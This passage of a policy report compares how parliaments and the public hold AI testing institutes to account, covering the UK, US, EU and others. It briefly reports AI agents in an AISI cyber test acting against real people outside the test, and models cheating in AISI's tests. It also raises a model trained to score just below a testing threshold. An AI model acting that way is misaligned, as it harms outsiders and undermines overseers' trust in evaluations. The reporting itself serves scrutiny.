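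The answers were no more specific in 2026. When an MP asked in February how adequate the government considered current risk modelling for frontier AI, Narayan described AISI's purpose but gave no assessment (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When asked how the government defined loss of control, Narayan replied that many experts took the possibility seriously and that AISI was researching it. In April Narayan answered a question about compulsory independent assessments by repeating the policy of regulating at the point of use.

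The least satisfactory answer came in March. An MP had asked what mechanisms AISI had for systematically receiving information about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical national infrastructure. Narayan wrote that close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing", but he named no mechanism. The incidents of the following summer showed that the question was a good one. A committee member could have asked it again immediately.

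At the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system from being deployed if they found significant risks early on. According to the committee's transcript, he cited the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets for automated decisions, and added that most other regulators check compliance after release. When she suggested that Britain had no real equivalent of the prior approval that medicines need, he pointed to AISI's work with developers before release. Her questions established that the government was relying on AISI, which has no power to block a deployment.

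Ministers have told Parliament more when the news was good. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a Lords exchange on 16 June in which a minister told peers that AISI had been among the few bodies allowed to examine Mythos and Fable before their release. After AISI lost early access to a new model that September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs on 12 October that the government had been working with companies and the US government "to retain access", and that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His statement did not mention the interruption, which newspapers had reported, or the White House's request that companies withhold models from AISI.

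That was a written statement, which ministers can publish without facing questions in the chamber. Parliament also learned of AISI's new name and focus through a written statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

### AISI before a committee

On 8 July 2026 two Commons committees questioned ministers whose responsibilities included AISI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) lists 105 questions to Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, and her department's top civil servant. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records evidence from Narayan and two other ministers. The business committee also asked for a meeting with AISI itself that month.

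AISI did not confirm the Business and Trade Committee's request for a meeting until September, and then offered a date during the parliamentary recess for the party conferences. On 7 September Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the meeting was "central" to the evidence the committee needed to finish its inquiry. The letter, which also went to Narayan, asked for a reply by 15 September. Byrne wrote to Narayan again on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan sent a short reply enclosing an article he had written for *The Times*.

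The committee, now renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, then invited AISI to a public hearing with the leading developers. It planned to ask the companies, among other things, whether they should be allowed to decide for themselves which models needed independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). At the hearing on 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first, the companies' representatives answered their evidence, and AISI appeared last.

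The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists de Zoete as a witness alongside the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary and a director general from the business department. This was sensible because the committee could question AISI's director and the policy officials together, but it also showed how unclear responsibility for AISI had become. Under the Commons' rules, the committee examines the business department and its associated public bodies. If AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, another committee is formally responsible for examining it.

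Byrne's verdict the next day was more about the government than AISI. He said in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". The committee kept its new inquiry open indefinitely to return to unanswered questions and check whether ministers kept their commitments. An open inquiry suits an institute whose work changes every few months better than a single report would. The inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth*, followed five weeks later.

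The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) most important warning of the year reached Parliament through the Prime Minister. On 30 November Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, and read out two passages from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. One gave AISI's belief, which it called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. AISI also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham's office published AISI's letter that afternoon and his own *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) that evening.

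Parliament learned of a grave warning within a day, as ministers intended when they called AISI an early warning system. But Burnham decided whether and when to release the letter. He was preparing to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and the letter helped his case. Nothing would have required him to publish a letter that criticised his own policy.

### When AISI had to explain its own failure

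In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people outside the test. The incident caused no real-world harm but was serious, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). AISI made the incident public on 4 August (Alspach, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, 2026). It published a report on what had happened and its response.

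Ministers told Parliament almost five weeks later, on 7 September. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) informed both Houses about several incidents at once, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said AISI had stopped all the relevant activity, investigated and published the results. He also said that existing good practice recommended by the National Cyber Security Centre, together with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. This is awkward for the government because AISI works closely with the centre. Narayan did not explain why a state institute had gone without these precautions.

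Three days before the statement, Onwurah wrote to ministers about OpenAI's incident. The letter did not mention AISI's own incident, which had been public for a month. On the day of the statement, Byrne wrote to de Zoete at AISI about the delayed meeting. These were the main Commons letters to ministers and AISI that week.

By then AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests. It promised to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests as they ran and reconsider how it designed them. On 1 October it announced that it had made these changes with the National Cyber Security Centre's support and could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). De Zoete appeared before the business committee twelve days later. On 23 October AISI published a further study of why the agents had behaved as they did, and Anthropic,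 whose model was involved in the most serious case, carried out its own.

AISI informed the public well. It disclosed the incident within weeks and returned to it twice, whereas OpenAI took about three months to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. AISI's accountability to Parliament was weaker. It chose its own remedy, which may well have been right, and decided when it was safe to resume, all before its director gave evidence at the October hearing. No law required AISI to disclose the incident, and a future director could decide to say less.

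A committee could still ask who approved open internet access, whether anyone had warned against it, and whether the people affected had received an explanation. If Parliament requires developers to report incidents, it should require AISI to do so too, since AISI runs the same dangerous models with their safeguards removed.

### Congress and the missing American reports

The American centre has the opposite accountability problem to AISI's, because Congress has strong powers over it but gets little information from it. Members began asking in August 2026 why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. The administration may have answered them privately, but on 8 November ABC News still described publication as halted.

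Hearings about money had gone better. In July Michael Kratsios told a House committee how hard it was to hire testers. An official who wants a bigger budget has good reason to answer questions about hiring fully, but much less reason to explain why the administration is withholding a test result.

A congressional committee could subpoena the instruction to stop publishing, if anyone wrote it down, although the majority party controls subpoenas and may not want to embarrass a president of its own party. Appropriators could also make part of the centre's funding conditional on it publishing assessments or explaining why it withheld them. This would be quicker than passing one of the bills to establish the centre in law, but Congress would have to renew the condition every year.

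The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is well suited to finding out what happened because its staff have a legal right to agency records. They could establish how many assessments the centre had completed, who decided to withhold them, and whether the centre had kept testing at the same rate. The agency would then have 180 days to tell Congress how it planned to respond to GAO's recommendations, though it could decline to follow them.

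The centre's move towards the White House would make congressional oversight harder. Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, hold Senate-confirmed posts, so Congress can question both. But presidents often claim a right to keep their staff's advice confidential, and GAO's access to White House papers is more open to dispute than its access to the Commerce Department's. Informal instructions may also leave no record for anyone to request.

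### The European Parliament and the AI Office

Members of the European Parliament can put written questions to the Commission and call its officials before committees. The committees for the internal market and for civil liberties have a joint working group that follows how the Commission applies the EU AI Act. The Commission must give the companies concerned reasons for its enforcement decisions, but it can keep a company's trade secrets from members of the Parliament.

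The Act also contains a reporting duty that neither AISI nor CAISSI has. By August 2028 the Commission must evaluate how the AI Office is working, including whether its powers and resources are sufficient, and report to the Parliament and the member states. The evaluation will come four years after the Act took effect, which is a long time for frontier AI, and the Commission will be evaluating its own office. However, legislators know in advance when the report is due and what it must cover.

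The European Court of Auditors can examine the AI Office independently. Its 2024 audit of the EU's AI policy covered investment and coordination, and came too early to assess the office's testing. The Parliament considers the auditors' findings each year when it decides whether to approve how the Commission carried out the budget. Refusing approval is a serious political rebuke, but the Parliament can dismiss only the Commission as a whole, by a two-thirds majority of votes cast, so the head of the office has little to fear from this power.

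### Australia, Canada, South Korea and Japan

Australian senators have an unusually direct way to scrutinise their institute. At estimates hearings, held several times a year, they can question departmental officials about almost any item of spending. The institute is a branch of a department, so senators can ask about it despite its small size. The planned regulator will also need an act of parliament, which gives parliament a chance to require the institute to report on its assessments.

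A Canadian House of Commons committee can require the government to respond to a report within 120 days. The auditor general can examine the industry department, which hosts the institute. Getting a single account of the institute's research would be harder, because the department would also have to explain work done by the National Research Council and CIFAR.

South Korea's National Assembly inspects the government every autumn. Its members question ministries and state-funded laboratories, including the one that hosts the institute, and can demand corrections on which the government must report back. The AI Basic Act strengthens their position by listing the institute's tasks, so they can ask about each one. A British MP cannot do the same with a ministerial policy paper, because ministers may have dropped it without saying so.

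Members of Japan's Diet can question ministers, and the cabinet normally has seven days to answer a written question. The Board of Audit can examine the agency that hosts the Japanese institute. But several ministries direct the institute together, so each minister can plausibly leave a difficult question to another.

The table below scores each model on the elements of Bovens's definition: explaining, questioning, judging and consequences. The British and American scores take account of events in 2026. The others are based on the powers legislators hold, whether or not they use them.

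| Institute | Duty to explain | Chance to question | Judgement | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Partial: ministers answer for AISI, but no act makes it report | Partial: the director gave evidence, three months after the first request to meet | Strong: committees publish critical findings | Weak: ministers can reject them, and MPs cannot vote on AISI's budget separately |
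| United States | Weak: no law requires the centre to publish, and it stopped | Partial: Congress can compel witnesses, but instructions may come informally from the White House | Partial: committees and GAO can report, but without published tests they have less to judge | Strong on paper: Congress sets the centre's funding and can attach conditions |
| European Union | Strong: the Act requires an evaluation by August 2028 | Partial: members can question the Commission, but company information may stay secret | Strong: auditors report, and the Parliament votes on past spending | Weak: the Parliament cannot dismiss the office's head |
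| Australia | Partial: the minister answers for a branch of his department | Strong: senators can question officials at estimates hearings | Partial: committees and auditors can report on the department | Weak: no separate statute or budget vote |
| Canada | Partial: the minister answers, but outside bodies do much of the research | Partial: no single witness can easily explain all the work | Partial: committees can require a response | Weak: the government can disagree |
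| South Korea | Partial: the law lists tasks but does not oblige the minister to operate the institute | Strong: yearly inspections include the host laboratory | Strong: the Assembly can demand corrections | Partial: the government must report back on them |
| Japan | Partial: several ministries share responsibility | Partial: ministers must answer, but can refer to one another | Partial: the Board of Audit can examine the host | Weak: legislators have little direct control over the institute |

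South Korea's rules score best overall, but a busy committee could spend a whole inspection on other matters. Britain's weaker rules have still led to a public hearing with AISI and a critical report on the government's policy, largely because two committee chairs took an interest.

### Whether legislators can judge the tests

These powers may be of limited use if legislators cannot understand what they are told. A score depends partly on how the testers set up the test, and few politicians could tell a sound test from a weak one. Legislators might also use an uncertain result against their opponents, and testers who expect that may stop giving frank answers. Some results are also classified, so a minister could not discuss them in an open hearing, whatever the members' technical expertise.

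The first part of this objection is weaker than it seems, because legislators do not have to assess the test themselves. They can ask when the company gave AISI access, whether AISI had enough time, what it recommended and whether the company followed the recommendations. The questions about AISI's own incident are similar. To get answers, a member needs persistence and some knowledge of how organisations fail, but does not need to be able to write a testing program.

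Members need help judging elicitation and other technical choices, and they can hire it. Commons committees appoint specialist advisers, and Parliament has its own office of scientific analysts. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, but GAO has since built a science and technology team. A committee could also ask another country's institute or a private evaluator to review a sample of tests in confidence and report on whether the methods were sound. The reviewer should not depend on AISI for money or access to models, which rules out some of the most qualified candidates.

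In October, the business committee heard from former employees first and put their evidence to the companies straight away. This let its members draw on one group of experts to question another. Former insiders know which questions a company or an institute would rather avoid, but they may have grievances or be out of date, so their evidence needs checking too.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, but Britain already has a partial solution in the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material. The committee oversees GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre, so it can already ask about the centre's part in designing AISI's Zero Energy test. The Prime Minister and the committee could agree to extend its remit to AISI's classified work without a new act. Its members could then check whether a minister who cites secret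 test results is describing them fairly. The public would see their report only after the Prime Minister had removed anything he judged too sensitive.

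## What institutes publish and what they withhold

Few legislators will see an institute's secret findings and the public will see none, so both have to judge an institute mainly by what it publishes. In 2026 AISI regularly published tests of named models, while the American centre stopped publishing its assessments.

### Five things an institute can disclose

If an institute publishes its methods, outside scientists can judge whether its tests are sound without learning how any particular model performed. A hospital or bank can use results for named models to see which product has a problem. Trends pooled across many models show how fast the technology is changing, but they don't help buyers choose a supplier. An institute can also disclose its advice to ministers, so the public can compare it with what the ministers then did.

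The fifth item, an institute's agreements with companies, gets the least attention. These agreements can set how long testers have access to a model and whether the company may correct, delay or block a report. Readers who can't see the agreements can't tell what the company had the chance to remove from a published result.

AISI has published something on all five. It helped write the international network's guidance on methods in July 2026, and it released its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December. Its letter of advice to the Prime Minister became public on 30 November because he chose to release it. The government's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is also public, but it states broad intentions and does not set terms for testing.

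The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is AISI's main publication on pooled trends. The UK government promised that it would appear regularly and said that it was "not intended to make policy recommendations". The report found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% two years earlier. Leaving out recommendations lets AISI's scientists publish such a figure without taking sides on regulation, but it also leaves others to judge whether the figure is a reason to act. In the government's announcement, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave an interpretation that flattered the government, saying the report showed how seriously the UK took the responsible development of AI.

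Some of AISI's findings reach the public through the developer instead, in the system card or model card it publishes with a new model. Transformer cites OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable as examples. AISI's trends report does not name the systems it covers, so it cannot be used to work out how often this happens. A developer that publishes first can choose which findings to mention and how to describe its fixes. If a card does not mention AISI, readers cannot tell whether the institute found nothing, found something the company left out, or never tested the model.

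### Brussels, Tokyo and Singapore

The AI Office's best-known publications are about what companies must do. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts had drafted, along with guidelines on who has to comply and a template for summarising training data. A lawyer who wants to know the rules would find these documents much more useful than AISI's trends report, but they are much less informative about what the models can do.

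The EU AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risks, while protecting trade secrets. The AI Office has a reason for caution that AISI lacks, because its test results could become evidence in a case against a company, and it would be unfair to publish an accusation before the company had answered it. That reason no longer applies once the Commission has reached a decision.

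The Japanese institute has concentrated on publishing methods. In September 2024 it issued guides to red-teaming and to evaluating AI safety. Japanese companies can use both to test their own products, and the institute avoids the arguments that follow when a government agency criticises a named model.

Singapore has been more willing to name models. In February 2025 its media development authority published the results of its 2024 cultural-stereotype exercise and named the four models that participants tested, which came from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and the national programme AI Singapore. The Singaporean and Japanese institutes also led a joint exercise in 2025 that tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. These subjects are easier to be open about than AISI's, because an example of a chatbot insulting an ethnic group may cause offence but does not help anyone make a weapon.

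### How the American centre stopped publishing

Until June 2026 the American centre, now called CAISSI, published detailed reports on named models. It released its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025 and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Four days later the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. The department took down the web page about them the same month and gave no reason.

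A week after President Trump signed the June executive order on testing, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. The centre was to continue testing models and sharing its findings inside government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account.

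The Journal's sources linked the pause to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. They also described a dispute over responsibilities. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. A White House spokeswoman said on the record only that carrying out the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Her statement did not explain why publication had stopped, and the administration is not known to have given a fuller explanation.

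Some members of the President's own party objected. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd accepted that the National Security Agency had an important role in testing, and that foreign states might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The halt therefore stopped the administration from using new reports of this kind to steer businesses away from such products.

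The halt was supposed to last while officials carried out the order. They finished the order's testing framework at the end of July, but ABC News still described publication as halted on 8 November. The centre has kept publishing on methods, including the DualChem benchmark in October and the draft guidance on uplift in November, but not the results of its tests on models.

### The testing framework that nobody outside can read

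The White House announced on 3 August that its framework for testing AI models was complete, but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A month later a coalition from the left and the right was calling for the framework's publication, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

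By then Protect Democracy, an American non-profit that litigates against abuses of executive power, had sued four agencies for the framework. It had requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to request federal agency records. It sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, with no law behind the process and no oversight from Congress or outside experts.

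The public evidence does not fully support Allen's description. If the framework is as voluntary as the White House says, a company can decline to take part and still release its model, and the president needs no statute to request participation. But a request is hard to refuse when it comes from a government that has already blocked a company's foreign sales. The framework's text would help show which description is more accurate.

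The White House's science office released the first documents, 132 pages in all, within two weeks. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus published screenshots showing many pages redacted with grey blocks. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in the documents except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told him that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

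In September, Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government and narrowed its request to four things: the framework, the terms on which companies join a government clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the "trusted partners" who get models early, and the legal authority for all of this. On 30 October the government refused to release the key documents despite the agreement, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) examines the letter and the accompanying index, in which the government had to describe each record it withheld. The government withheld all 30 records in full, a total of 60 pages.

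The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The record the government offered on legal authority is a May draft of the executive order. The other 28 records are messages, nearly all emails, in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, so officials were approving recipients five weeks before they finished the framework. No record is described as the terms for GOLD EAGLE.

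The government cited national security among its reasons for withholding the framework. That exemption covers only properly classified information, but the framework was reportedly unclassified in August. Either officials classified some or all of it later, which the rules allow in some circumstances, or the August description was wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the exemptions as of 6 November, and the framework was still unpublished.

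### Where freedom of information law applies and where it stops

FOIA forced the government to disclose the number, type and dates of its records. A judge can also read the withheld pages in private and decide whether the exemptions apply. Even when part of a record is exempt, the agency must release any non-exempt part it can reasonably separate. The government says that nothing in the 60 pages can be separated. This claim is more plausible for an email listing a company's customers than for all seven pages of a framework that officials had called unclassified.

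The act does not cover Congress, the President's closest advisers or private companies, but it does cover the offices that Cairncross and Kratsios run, so Protect Democracy could sue them. As more of CAISSI's work moves to those offices, officials can more often argue that a document belongs to the President's confidential communications, as they did in October. Agencies can also withhold commercial information that a company keeps private and gave them in confidence. The AI Security and Innovation Act would go further and exempt everything a developer supplied voluntarily.

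Britain's AISI is subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000 because it is part of a government department. Officials can withhold information if releasing it would damage commercial interests or relations with another state, but they usually have to weigh that damage against the public interest in disclosure. They do not have to do this for information that comes from the intelligence agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so the public probably cannot obtain its review of the Zero Energy test. The Information Commissioner can order a department to release documents, although ministers have a rarely used power to override the order.

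If AISI became an arm's-length body, it would not automatically remain subject to the Freedom of Information Act. When Parliament created the research agency ARIA, it exempted the agency from the act to spare it paperwork. Ministers could make the same case for AISI. Parliament should reject it, because AISI would already be more distant from ministers, and outsiders would lose one of their few ways to question it.

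In Australia, a freedom of information request led to the release of the ministerial submissions on its institute's tasks. In the EU, a 2001 regulation gives residents a right to see Commission documents, with exceptions for commercial interests and ongoing investigations. Japan's disclosure law for public agencies covers the body that hosts its institute. Singapore has no general freedom of information act, so the public depends on what the institute and its sponsors decide to release.

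### Whether secrecy has to be all or nothing

Governments give four main reasons for withholding test results: the results contain dangerous detail, they belong to a company, publishing them would end the institute's access to models, and publishing them would damage national security. Each can justify withholding some information, but they are weaker reasons for withholding everything, because an institute could give cleared officials the full results, legislators a summary and the public the conclusions.

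Suppose an institute finds that a new model gives novices real help in growing a virus. Officials with security clearance would see the questions, the model's answers and the laboratory protocols. Legislators would learn which model it was, how long the institute had it, how much it helped novices, what the institute recommended and what the developer did in response. The public would learn that the model had crossed a threshold and whether the developer had fixed the problem before release.

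An institute can publish its results while withholding dangerous detail. AISI, for example, has published how long its specialists needed to defeat a model's biological safeguards, but not how they did it. Even so, if an institute reports that a named model's safeguards fail in ten minutes before the developer has fixed them, criminals learn which model to try first. People who find flaws in ordinary software often give the manufacturer about 90 days to repair them before going public, and an institute could do the same. The delay is less useful with an open-weight model, since the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

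Concern about cyber attacks and weapons reportedly led to the American halt. That concern would therefore justify cutting technical passages or delaying a report until a fix was ready, but it does not obviously justify stopping all the reports, including those on Chinese models that anyone can download and test.

Commercial confidentiality is a strong reason to withhold test results before a model's release, when competitors could learn what is coming from a leaked score and the company's share price could move. After release, anyone with an account can test the model, so the company has much less to protect. The names of trusted partners are a harder case because, according to the government, they come from confidential customer lists. A committee could read the names in private and check whether officials had favoured anyone. Secrecy can also disadvantage smaller developers, who may have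 to guess what the American rules require, while three of the largest developers have seen a draft.

The argument about future access is the hardest to answer while testing is voluntary, because a company embarrassed by a report can withhold its next model. Even a mild conclusion may embarrass it. AISI's experience offers some reassurance. It reported in July 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had cheated in its tests, and in November OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before release. That is only one case, and nobody outside AISI knows what it has decided not to publish for fear of losing access. It would help to agree in advance that the company can correct factual errors and ask for a delay, but not block the conclusion. The institute could publish those terms. A legal right to test models would remove most of the problem.

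National security justifies the most secrecy. A classified test may reveal what a government knows about an enemy's weapons or which of its own systems it cannot defend, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Some results should stay with cleared officials and a few legislators. The intelligence committees of the US Congress can already receive such material, though other committees usually deal with CAISI. These reasons do not justify withholding which companies take part in the American framework, how a model's developer can contest a decision, or what law the government relies on. The government could publish those parts with the thresholds blacked out.

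A serious weakness of graded disclosure is that the officials who hold the full results also write the summary for legislators and the conclusion for the public, and they may have the most to lose from candour. Readers without the full results could not tell a misleading conclusion from an honest one, so someone with access to everything and no stake in the result would have to confirm that the shorter versions were fair. In the United States, the Commerce Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports to both Congress and the department, could do this for CAISSI. But CAISSI's senior staff are moving to the White House, which has no inspector general.

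## How institutes consult and involve the public

People can use published reports and freedom of information requests to learn what an institute has already done. Public engagement can bring in their views while the institute is still deciding what to test or how to respond to a result. Governments use the term "public engagement" for activities that give the public very different amounts of influence.

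Suppose an institute plans to test chatbots that people use for companionship. It would be studying the public if it counted how many people use them, and informing the public if it published advice on their risks. It would be consulting the public if it invited comments on its plan and considered them before going ahead. People outside the institute would have a part in the decision only if they had some power over it, for example if a panel of users could add a test to the plan. Studying and informing the public may be worthwhile, but they count as engagement only if people's views can change what the institute does.

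### From surveys to advisory seats

AISI's best-known work with the public is research on how people use AI. In December 2025 it published survey results showing that a third of British people used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction (eWeek, *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy*, 2025). About 4% relied on it daily for emotional purposes. AISI's persuasion experiments also use members of the public as subjects. Such findings can influence AISI's priorities by showing that a habit is common enough to matter, but questions about people's habits don't let them say what AISI should examine.

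AISI consulted mainly specialists on risk thresholds. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, AISI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, brought together people from AI companies, non-profits, the AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the participants wanted governments to involve the public continuously in setting thresholds.

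The OECD had already held an open consultation on the subject in 2024. Anyone could answer its six questions online for about two months, but only 45 people did, and at least three of them had also taken part in a parallel survey of experts.

In the United States, anyone can comment on the draft guidance on uplift studies that the national testing centre issued in November 2026. The guidance is technical, so most useful comments will presumably come from companies and researchers. NIST, the centre's host agency, also runs a consortium whose members work together on tests and standards. More than 280 organisations joined after NIST announced it in 2023, and NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* lists civil society groups among those the consortium was meant to bring together.

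On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and gave it new aims, including promoting American AI. One of its six task groups writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that then enter a process led by the private sector. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that members include local governments, non-profits and large technology companies, and that applicants must be able to contribute expertise, products, data or models. A patients' group could join only if NIST accepted its members' experience as expertise.

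India consulted outsiders before it founded its institute. On 7 October 2024 officials met companies, industry bodies, universities, consultancies and civil society groups to ask what the institute's structure and mandate should be and how it should work with its counterparts abroad (OdishaBytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). The companies included Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

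One of the civil society groups was the Digital Empowerment Foundation, a New Delhi non-profit that works with marginalised communities. It had submitted written suggestions three days before the meeting, in *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute's Stakeholder Consultation* (2024). In an answer published by the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of India's parliament, the government described the meeting's attendees and purpose, but not what had changed as a result. The meeting was well timed, since ministers did not announce the institute until January 2025.

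The EU AI Act provides for an advisory forum in which industry, small firms, academics and civil society advise the Commission. This gives outside groups a standing role, but the Commission chooses most of the members and need not follow their advice. Participants in Singapore's 2024 exercise on cultural stereotypes tested the models themselves, so they contributed findings as well as opinions, though the organisers had already chosen the subject.

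None of these arrangements lets the public vote on what an institute tests or how much risk is acceptable. The American consortium comes closest to sharing decisions, because its members help write the drafts, but only organisations can join.

### Whom people would trust to judge

The most carefully gathered British evidence comes from *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers drew their sample from a randomly recruited panel, and 62% of those invited took part. They oversampled people with low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people, groups that surveys often miss.

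The Ada Lovelace Institute ran a further poll on regulation in late 2025, which its associate director Imogen Parker described in an opinion piece, *Great (public) expectations* (2025). Three American surveys asked more directly whom people would trust: one by the polling company Gallup, one by researchers at the think tank RAND (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*), and one by the polling company Verasight (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

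| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 UK residents, October–November 2024 | Who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely? | Independent regulator 58%; companies developing AI 58% |
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | As AI becomes more capable, "who would you trust most to manage and operate" it? | "None of the above" came first; multinational and public-private partnerships were the most popular actual choices |
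| Gallup | US adults, 2025 | Who should test AI systems for safety before release? | Independent experts 72%; government 48%; each company 37% |
| Parker | 1,928 UK adults, late 2025 | Is it important that AI is regulated independently? | Important 89%; "not at all" important 1% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | Not familiar enough to say 56%; US government 30%; Anthropic 14% |
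| Verasight | The same | Who should have the final say when the government and companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%; companies 16%; not sure 35% |

Few people in either country want companies to be the only judges of their own models. But the British respondents still thought companies should bear responsibility, and those under 45 put more of it on companies than on a regulator. In the same survey, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm, a power AISI does not have.

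Many respondents had no settled view. More than half of Verasight's sample declined to choose between the government and Anthropic. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of those respondents may have distrusted everyone on the list. Their question also asked about managing and operating AI, so respondents could not say that they wanted a company to run a model and a public institute to test it.

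Gallup's result is the most relevant to institutes, but it is ambiguous. AISI employs experts and is part of the government, so either the 72% or the 48% could apply to it. The gap between the two figures suggests that people would trust an institute more if they saw it as independent of ministers, which is some support for making AISI an arm's-length body.

Survey results depend heavily on wording. Parker reports that 89% wanted companies to hold back AI products until they were proven safe, "even if this slows things down". The statement mentions the downside only vaguely, and few people will argue for unsafe products. A question that named a specific delay, such as a six-month wait for a medical tool, would be a harder test of the same opinion.

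In June 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI, 2026) asked Americans about government tests that "would focus on national security risks". A minister could not infer from support for those tests whether people also wanted tests for discrimination. University of Maryland researchers handled wording better in a 2025 survey on autonomous weapons. Before asking 1,202 adults for a view, they gave them a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both sides had checked.

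Opinions of institutions also change with the government of the day. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the US government's ability to regulate AI. An institute that based its remit on a poll about trust in government might therefore lose its support at the next election even if its work stayed the same. British and American answers also do not apply everywhere. People in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

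More recent surveys also found support for regulation in general. *UK Compass*, a 2026 study based on focus groups and 2,774 British adults, found that the public overwhelmingly favoured more active regulation. In the United States, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little. These findings strengthen the case for some legislation, but they do not show what an institute should test, because someone who wants more regulation may be worried about weapons, jobs or deepfakes.

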